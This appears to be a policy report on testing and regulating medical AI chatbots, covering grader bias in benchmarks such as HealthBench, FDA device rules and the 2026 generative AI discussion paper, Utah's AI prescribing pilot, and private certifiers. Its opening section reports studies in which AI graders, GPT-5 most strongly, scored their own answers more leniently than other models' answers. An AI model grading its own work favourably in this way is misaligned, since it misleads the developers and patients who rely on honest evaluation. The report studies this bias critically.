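*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes tests in which 12 models from five families answered questions and graded the answers, including their own. The first tests used programming tasks, where software can check whether an answer is right. When code failed a check, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as an unrelated model's. These errors were rare, because GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, with 97% of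 its decisions correct. Among answers that were similarly hard to grade, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands.

HealthBench has no such answer key, so the standard was the majority vote of five graders from different model families. Relative to this panel, and adjusting for each grader's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself almost 11. The Llama and Claude graders showed no self-preference on HealthBench.

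The bias was stronger for negative criteria, which take points away, and for criteria about emergency referrals. This is a problem for safety testing because rubrics penalise dangerous advice mainly through negative criteria.

These results don't show that OpenAI's HealthBench scores are 4.6 points too high. OpenAI grades that test with GPT-4.1, which wasn't one of the 12 models and doesn't grade its own answers when OpenAI tests a newer model. The closest comparison is GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, which scored GPT-5 about 2 points lower than the panel did. So there is evidence that GPT-5 favours its own answers on HealthBench, but little evidence that OpenAI's models favour each other's.

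HealthBench Professional is more vulnerable to self-preference because its grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models compared at launch. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points, and self-preference as large as GPT-5's would be enough to reverse their order. Self-preference wouldn't explain the later rise to 64.7, because if GPT-5.4 favours its own answers over its successors', the scores understate OpenAI's progress since then.

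In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found self-preference in newer models too. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked on OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers measured bias by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias was two places.

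All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The two OpenAI models had the largest biases, at 2.94 and 2.22 places, and Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97. Hiding the authors' names did not remove the bias, which was slightly smaller when the researchers revealed them. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference.

Self-preference is probably weaker in a HealthBench-style test, because Pombal and colleagues found it was much stronger when graders compared answers directly than when they decided on one yes-or-no criterion at a time. The doctors' review in the Stanford study is unfinished, so it isn't yet clear how far each model's ranking of its own answers departs from expert judgement.

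The obvious improvement is to use a panel of graders from several companies. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, majority voting reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders. A panel costs more, but a developer should be willing to pay for one if it wants outsiders to believe that it narrowly beat a rival.

### What agreement with doctors is worth

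OpenAI's main defence of its grader is that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid show why that is less reassuring than it sounds. They looked at 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors each decided whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| Doctors' decisions | GPT-4.1 passed the answer | GPT-4.1 failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed it | 3,175 | 221 |
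| They disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both failed it | 246 | 205 |

All three agreed in only 66% of the examples. With only the doctors' judgments to check against, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%.

The pattern of disagreement is more troubling than the total. When both doctors found an error, GPT-4.1 still passed the answer in 246 of 451 cases, or 55%. Doctors also miss many errors. When one doctor failed an answer, the other passed it 58% of the time, while GPT-4.1 passed it 71% of the time. A grader can therefore match doctors' overall rate of agreement, mostly by agreeing about good answers, while being more lenient about the bad answers, which matter most in a safety test.

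*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 judgements that OpenAI released, from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others, and another 15.8% came from differences between the criteria. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. These two can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

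Removing the votes of seven outlier doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so OpenAI couldn't solve the problem by excluding a few unusual doctors. Missing information had a clearer effect. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty.

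OpenAI could probably make its test more consistent by filling in the missing details, but that would make it less realistic, because real patients leave details out. An independent benchmark graded by doctors would face the same trade-off. Disagreement among graders is a reason to distrust small differences in anyone's scores, and it doesn't particularly favour OpenAI.

### Long answers

Longer answers tend to score better. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, even after controlling for which model wrote it. Models also write much longer answers than doctors do. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers run from 200 to 500 words.

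Some of this advantage is fair, because a longer answer can contain more useful advice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that wordiness had little effect on its AI grader when the recommended actions stayed the same. But it raises the concern that detailed rubrics may reward exhaustive, checklist-style answers, which fits language models' known tendency to recommend too many tests.

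A frightened parent may overlook the instruction to go to hospital if it's the ninth of 12 recommendations. Unnecessary tests can also do harm. OpenAI's length penalty doesn't directly address the order of the advice or whether a patient could follow it.

### Results nobody publishes

Kucharski asks whether OpenEvidence would have treated a bad result on the licensing exam as a weakness to fix or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine. If a company publicises an exam when it does well and dismisses it when it does badly, the exam can only help its reputation.

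Even small choices about how to run a test can raise the published score. Suppose a team can defend ten slightly different ways of running a test, and the scores typically vary by about 2 points. Publishing the best of the ten would add about 3 points on average, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, even though every run was legitimate.

Selective reporting is hard to measure because outsiders can't see the unpublished results. OpenAI has published some unflattering results, which is a reason to trust it more than a company that announces only its successes, but readers still can't tell what else it left out.

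It would help if developers set the rules of their benchmarks before testing. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) settled its questions, weights, grading procedure and length adjustment on May 1, 2026, before testing any of its ten AI systems. A developer could do the same and publish the plan with a date. It could still choose a plan that suited its product, but it couldn't change the plan after seeing the scores.

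### What a high average leaves out

An accurate score can still hide rare harm. OpenAI's physician advisers judged 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses safe and accurate. At that rate, 4,000 responses in every million would be unsafe or inaccurate. If the doctors rated one response in each of the 6,924 conversations, they rejected about 28, and sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be between 2,700 and 5,800 per million.

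A failed response doesn't necessarily injure a patient. It might fail because of a wrong publication date, and a clinician would catch some of the serious mistakes. If one in 20 of the 4,000 failures per million responses were dangerous, that would be 200 dangerous responses, and if half were, it would be 2,000. OpenAI's figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A short description of each of the 28 or so failures would be more useful to a hospital than a more precise failure rate.

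Benchmark averages can similarly hide failures in one area. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, contrasts its pass thresholds with HealthBench's "compensatory" scoring, in which a model can make up for those failures with points from another area. A model that scored zero on all 482 of HealthBench's emergency referrals and 66.4 on everything else would average 60, the same as a model that scored 60 throughout.

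Averages also hide variation between attempts, since a chatbot can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Newer models may well be more consistent. But a patient gets one answer, not an average, so developers should report the worst results alongside the mean.

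There was also no group of doctors handling the same 6,924 conversations for comparison. Doctors give unsafe answers too, so nobody can say whether 4,000 failures per million is better or worse than the care patients would otherwise get.

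## The case for government review before and after release

OpenAI's physician advisers seem to have rejected about 28 responses from ChatGPT for Clinicians before its release, and nobody outside the company knows how dangerous those responses were. A hospital can ask for a description of each one, but OpenAI is free to refuse. A regulator with the right powers could demand the descriptions and keep the product off the market until OpenAI provided them.

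Universities can test a product and hospitals can decline to buy it, but only a public authority can hold all competing companies to the same standard, take a dangerous product off the market, and force a company to hand over evidence. Supporters of government review think these powers are essential.

A common standard could also help companies that already behave well. A developer that publishes its chatbot's worst failures may look less safe than a rival that publishes only an average, even if its own chatbot is safer. If every developer had to publish the same figures, a developer would lose fewer sales by being open about its failures.

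### The maker usually still runs the tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but as with drugs, the maker usually designs the study, pays for it and submits the results. So external regulation doesn't by itself mean independent testing. A typical device study can be much like a company benchmark, with the maker controlling the cases and the grading.

Unlike self-regulation, government review lets someone outside the company reject a product. Companies can discuss a planned study with the FDA in advance, so reviewers can object before testing starts if the test cases are too easy. Reviewers can also ask for missing data, and lying to them can be a crime. A company that gets a bad result can keep it quiet by not applying, but then it can't legally sell the product for that use.

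The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on a device's route to market. Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. "FDA-cleared" can mean only that a product seems about as safe and effective as an older one. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device use the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which has the highest standard of evidence.

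The FDA also has little experience with chatbots. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but the US health department told MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device, meaning one that produces new text, images or other content. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one cleared device, UpDoc, as having a language-model function. The department and Innolitics may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

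### When US law treats software as a device

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention mainly from labels and advertising, though it can also consider a product's design. Two products with identical code can therefore have different legal status.

Congress excluded some software from this definition in 2016. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt if it has nothing to do with disease. Software that advises clinicians, known as clinical decision support, is exempt if it meets four conditions, which the law firm Covington sets out roughly as follows:

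1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition relies on the clinician to catch errors. That is reasonable when a doctor sees a suggested drug next to a guideline she knows well, but less so when she asks about a field that isn't her own, as OpenEvidence's users often do. She can read the references but may not notice what they leave out.

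The FDA also declines to regulate some software that meets the definition of a device. When it uses this enforcement discretion, it doesn't expect the maker to apply for review or register the product, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The usual examples are low-risk tools such as medication reminders. The FDA can withdraw its discretion later without a new law, so their legal status is less certain than that of products Congress excluded.

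### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on both decision support and wellness products without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the new documents with the old ones in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, was a device. The FDA now uses enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether its own product needs review.

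The FDA also used to treat any software that scored a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. It now gives examples of risk scores that it won't review, such as one that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance doesn't say how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must extend to be exempt from review.

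By this reasoning, a sepsis alert needs review because it warns of an emergency that may be hours away. The FDA authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024. By then, hospitals had used the Epic Sepsis Model for years without FDA review, so a written rule doesn't guarantee review.

The wellness guidance had a larger effect on consumer products. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, that estimating blood pressure was inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Now a wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker avoids medical claims and meets other conditions. The device can suggest seeing a health professional but can't tell the user that the reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and it's hard to see how withholding the reason for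 the suggestion makes anyone safer.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Covington doesn't consider the decision-support guidance a fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the earlier policy remains. Gonzalez and Newberger expect many more wellness products to reach the market without review, and they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They advise device companies, which benefit from lighter rules, so their concern deserves some weight.

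### Why a health chatbot can fall outside review

The exemption for clinical decision support covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't apply when ChatGPT answers patients. Whether ChatGPT is a medical device then depends on what OpenAI intends it to do. When OpenAI launched its health feature in January 2026, it said the feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the FDA accepts that description, the feature isn't a medical device, even if many people use it to diagnose themselves.

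MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, and Covington notes that the January guidance on decision support doesn't cover health chatbots or symptom checkers. A disclaimer isn't a complete legal defence, since the FDA can also consider marketing and design. Arguably, a product that connects to a user's medical records and explains lab results has a medical purpose whatever its terms of use say.

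The FDA has good reason to be cautious, because a rule covering anything people use for medical questions would also cover search engines and library books. Unlike a book, a chatbot responds to one person's details, often with a recommendation, but it also provides general information. A man might start by asking what causes heartburn, which is general education, and ten messages later be told to take an antacid and wait. The purpose of a conversation can therefore change partway through, but the legal categories assume that a product's purpose is fixed.

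### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up this problem on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't settle whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out the ideas in it. The paper covers only products that already count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises it for not explaining which generative AI products those are.

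The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. Of two products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Similarly, Innolitics reports that advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on potential harm, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

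Some details of the scheme fit chatbots well. The FDA wants to assess whole conversations because a chatbot can become more directive as a conversation goes on. In its view, an instruction is still an instruction if the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor". It also counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency visits as harms, so a developer couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital.

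#### An exam, then supervised practice

For review before release, the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from how doctors qualify. Medical students pass exams, practise under supervision and face later checks, but they are not tested on every patient they might see. The FDA thinks a chatbot may need similar treatment because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

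The exam would be a benchmark with up to ten elements, depending on the product. Innolitics lists three on safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope, and admitting uncertainty. Six others cover knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication, consistency over repeated runs, and performance in different groups of patients. The tenth applies to products that plan and carry out tasks. HealthBench's headline figure does not score each element separately. A regulator that did so would catch a chatbot whose thorough explanations made up for missed emergencies in its overall score.

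The product would then need clinical confirmation. A developer might run it on old patient records, or in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff. The developer could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows new patients from the start. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study.

Two of the proposed rules would address weaknesses in OpenAI's benchmarks. One would require the developer to test the final product, not just the model inside it. That matters because most of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over doctors came from the workspace around the model. The other would require graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the company applying and the company that made the model inside the product. OpenAI could not use GPT-5.4 to grade ChatGPT for Clinicians in an application to the FDA.

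Setting the pass mark is a harder problem. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that a product might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". These could be very different standards. If a chatbot only had to beat the 13% that physicians scored on HealthBench without AI, it would pass easily, whether or not it was safe. Someone would have to decide how the comparison doctors work, how long they have and whether they can use AI, and each decision would change the pass mark.

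#### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes monitoring methods such as repeating the benchmark, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

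The argument for review after release is that tests before release can miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 2,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 cases would miss the problem about 61% of the time. The company could spend a great deal on a larger test, or it could release the product and monitor it for failures.

But monitoring detects a problem only after it has reached patients. If 10,000 people use the chatbot each week, about five get dangerous advice. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week would come across an example roughly once every ten weeks, by which time about 50 people would have had dangerous advice. The clinicians might also fail to recognise it. They would find an example sooner by reviewing the conversations most likely to go wrong, such as those that mention chest pain.

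Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that studies before release can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale. Its clients would save money, so it isn't neutral, though its point about small companies is probably right. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

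The FDA has already started a pilot along these lines, called TEMPO, in which digital health companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Whether such exemptions are wise depends on how quickly the regulator can respond when the data look bad, because one that can stop a product within days can tolerate more uncertainty than one that needs a year.

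### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments by its October deadline, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of reducing risk. This concern is fair because if an "action-directing" product needs a clinical study and a "non-directive" one doesn't, a developer could reword "go to hospital now" as "some people with these symptoms go to hospital", and patients would be worse off.

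The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks, with standards that the FDA develops alongside industry. Tests of specific tasks make sense, because a chatbot that explains lab results well may be poor at triage. But the FDA's plan already ties the benchmark to each product's intended use, so the two sides may be closer than the Chamber's wording suggests. Industry involvement in setting the pass mark is a bigger issue. Companies know a lot about testing, but if they also control the standard, external regulation starts to turn back into self-regulation.

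The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing tools are riskier, and says that risk depends on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This partly undermines its argument, because most people using a chatbot at home have no qualified person reviewing the output.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Supporters of self-regulation start from the same premise, but the provider groups use it to argue for developer accountability. Believing that developers should produce the evidence and be held accountable for their failures doesn't require believing that they should also decide whether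 the evidence is good enough.

Provider groups also have their own interests, since a doctor who follows bad advice from software may face a malpractice claim. But Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and that this is "not always happening". If vendors don't do this, hospitals have to, and many have less money for it than NYU.

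Industry and its users also disagreed in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in practice. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted no new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association also asked for better reporting of injuries and malfunctions involving AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

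Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the authority to do all this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes their worries about devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA regulates products, while states license doctors, and a chatbot that diagnoses and prescribes is a product that does some of a doctor's work.

None of this is likely to produce binding rules soon. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later.

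### Vetting companies instead of products

The FDA has already tried a faster kind of review. Its Software Precertification pilot, announced in 2017, included nine companies, among them Apple, Roche and Google's sister company Verily. The FDA planned to appraise each company's approach to quality, safety and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and would report on how the software performed in use.

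The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that it couldn't put the approach into practice without new legislation from Congress. The pilot had also produced limited evidence, because the FDA could try the method on only a few products within its existing review routes.

So the pilot didn't show that vetting companies is unsafe, or that it works. There is reason to doubt that vetting can replace testing products, because careful companies also make mistakes. A good appraisal of OpenAI might have predicted that it would openly correct its first HealthBench Professional scores for GPT-6 Astra, but it couldn't have caught the error.

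The legal lesson applies to the 2026 discussion paper. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before release mostly fit its existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring after release may require new authority. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before release and then found that it couldn't enforce the monitoring, patients would lose the protection of stronger evidence without getting reliable monitoring in return.

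### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting AI prescribe. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

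This design is reasonable because the AI gains independence only as evidence builds up, but the numbers of patients are small. If the true rate of harm were 3%, the chance of seeing no harm in the first 100 patients would be about 5% (0.97^100). Seeing no harm would therefore make a rate above 3% unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out 2%.

In general, the upper 95% bound after *n* patients without harm is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 divided by *n*:

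| Patients without any harm | Upper 95% bound on the rate of harm | Harms per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A bound of 0.6% is probably good enough for acne creams, where the typical harm is irritated skin, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner. A state that used the same 100- and 500-patient stages for riskier medicines would be accepting far more danger.

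Even these bounds overstate the evidence for the AI's safety, because a physician can stop a bad prescription during the first stage. An absence of harm in that stage shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. The 400 patients in the second stage provide the first evidence about the AI by itself, and zero harms among them would give a bound of about 0.75%. For the first 100 patients, the number of prescriptions the physician rejected or changed is more useful, and Utah and Nolla should publish it.

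A pilot can also miss risks that affect only a small group of patients. Doctors generally advise against retinoids, a common type of acne cream, during pregnancy. If 1% of the pilot's patients were pregnant and didn't mention it, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 patients included none of them. The AI could then pass the first stage without anyone learning whether it asks about pregnancy. Testers can cover this case with a few vignettes before the pilot starts, which is one reason to use both benchmarks and supervised practice.

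### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law covers more decision-support software than US law does. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, on a scale from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest). It is in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before sale, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. However, manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. This creates a conflict of interest that FDA reviewers don't have in the same form.

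The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These apply to AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, though the EU has postponed them for such devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the requirements for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed relying mainly on device law for medical AI, which would exempt manufacturers from most of the Act's separate high-risk requirements.

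Neither law fully covers chatbots. EU device law also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general chatbot can fall outside it if the manufacturer disclaims medical use. Europe is stricter than the United States when a manufacturer declares a medical purpose, but it isn't clearly stricter otherwise.

Great Britain still uses device rules based on an older EU directive. These rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers can declare that their own products comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework.

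The MHRA also runs a test scheme called the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on real products to find out where the current rules fail. It chose five products for the first round, including software that drafts radiology reports, and seven for a second round in 2025. Taking part doesn't give a company permission to sell its product. The scheme mainly helps the regulator learn before it writes rules, which seems sensible when few regulators have much experience with generative AI.

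### Penalties after the fact

A government can also punish companies for false claims without reviewing products first. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

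The investigation shows that a public authority can compel evidence from a chatbot's developer even when the chatbot isn't a medical device. In principle, the FTC could ask for unpublished benchmark runs. However, the investigation isn't specifically about health, and a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

In 2015 the FTC acted against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that claimed to assess melanoma risk from photographs, alleging that the marketers lacked adequate evidence. MelApp's marketer agreed to pay $17,963 and one of Mole Detective's marketers $3,930. Sums that small would not deter a large company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can if the company later violates an FTC order. States have similar laws, and Texas used its own in a 2024 settlement with the hospital AI company Pieces Technologies over accuracy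 claims.

Strict enforcement in deception cases may also encourage developers to publish fewer safety figures, because a company that makes no claims cannot be punished for misleading ones. A duty to publish would prevent this, but Congress or a regulator would have to create one.

Lawsuits by injured patients are the other main penalty. US law is still unsettled on when a chatbot counts as a product, which affects how easily a patient can sue its maker. In the EU, a new product liability directive clearly covers software, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. If a company doesn't comply, the court will in some cases be able to presume that its product was defective.

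Government review can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Clearance through 510(k), a less strict route, generally doesn't block them. If the FDA granted premarket approval to an unsafe health chatbot, injured patients could find it harder to win compensation than if the FDA had never reviewed it. This isn't a reason to avoid review, but it makes a careless review more harmful.

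### Whether review can keep up

The most common objection to review before release is that models change too quickly. The FDA's goal for a 510(k) decision is 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the company. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant after about that long. If the FDA had to review each version from scratch, patients would often use an older and possibly less safe model while the FDA reviewed a better one.

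The main reply is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company's original application describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without applying again. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, and Congress formally authorised them in 2022.

Suppose the FDA clears a triage chatbot with a plan that lets its developer update the model. Before each update, the developer must test the new version on 2,000 cases, and it must miss no more than 1% of the emergencies and do about as well as before for every age group. If a new version raises the overall score from 94% to 96% but misses 1.4% of emergencies, the developer can't release it under the plan without fixing the problem or applying to the FDA again.

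A test like this needn't delay releases much, because an automated benchmark takes only hours. The objection about speed is therefore much stronger against requiring a new clinical trial for every version than against repeating a benchmark. Monthly updates may not always be worth protecting either, since some updates make a product worse at particular tasks.

Change plans have weaknesses. A developer that runs the same cases every month will gradually learn how to pass them, deliberately or not. The FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data, which would help if they kept the cases secret and replaced them regularly. A plan also can't cover changes nobody foresaw. If a chatbot that gave written advice starts to interpret photographs of moles, that is a new medical task, and the FDA should review it as one.

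Many health products also depend on a model from another company. A hospital's chatbot might run on an OpenAI model that OpenAI updates on its own schedule, so the chatbot could change without its maker doing anything. The FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. Manufacturers could require advance notice in their contracts, or keep using a fixed version until they have tested the next one. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

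Change plans are flexible, but they only bind companies whose products go through review. A start-up that sells a cleared triage chatbot would have to test every update against its plan, while OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT's health answers overnight.

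## The case for certifiers, professional bodies and hospitals as checkers

Hospitals use a lot of software that the FDA doesn't review because it doesn't count as a medical device. One response is for the health system to check software itself. Private certifiers would inspect products or the hospitals that use them, professional bodies would set standards for their specialties, and each hospital would test software on its own patients.

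These checkers appeal mainly because they can move faster than a regulator and know more about clinical work than a developer. A private body can rewrite its standard in months, while the FDA has been consulting on AI devices since 2019. Clinicians also notice things that a developer's data may not show. For example, night nurses might know that a sepsis alert goes off so often on the surgical ward that nobody looks at it any more, even if its maker knows only that it detects 80% of cases. Unlike universities, hospitals can also act on what they find by refusing to buy the product.

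Among professional bodies, the American College of Radiology has probably gone furthest in checking AI. Since 2024 it has recognised imaging departments that keep a list of their AI tools, test each one before use and continue to monitor it. It also runs a registry that compares the software's findings on a scan with the radiologist's. Radiologists read the scans anyway, so the comparison takes little extra work. Nobody routinely records a second opinion on ChatGPT's answers to people at home, so this kind of checking does little for people who use chatbots on their own.

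### The Coalition for Health AI

The best-known private effort in the United States is the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. Its early members included the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Duke, Google and Microsoft, and by 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations.

CHAI's most ambitious idea was a network of assurance laboratories. Shah, Halamka and colleagues set out the plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2023), a *JAMA* article whose authors included coalition leaders and two federal officials. A developer would send its model to a laboratory, perhaps at a large academic hospital. The laboratory would run the model on patient records the developer had never seen, compare its predictions with what happened to those patients, and report how well it performed for different groups of patients. This would be a big improvement on most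 company benchmarks because the developer couldn't pick the cases or grade the results, though it would still matter who paid for the testing and who decided whether to publish the results.

CHAI also designed a model card, a standard form on which a developer states what a product is for, what data it learned from, how it performed in tests and what its known limits are. The cards make products easier to compare, but developers fill them in themselves. If a company tested its tool only on easy cases, the card will show excellent performance.

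Critics object to the influence of large companies in the coalition. At a congressional hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican and a doctor, said that a certifying role for a group with members like Google and Microsoft looked like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. The Trump administration has also shown little enthusiasm for the coalition. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told Politico in October 2025 that the group didn't speak for his department.

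Large firms could benefit from their position without being dishonest. Suppose a standard requires developers to test at five hospitals in different regions. Patients might well be safer, but Microsoft can arrange those tests much more easily than a start-up with eight employees. Some academic hospitals also have a conflict of interest, because they build their own AI tools and could end up testing a competitor's.

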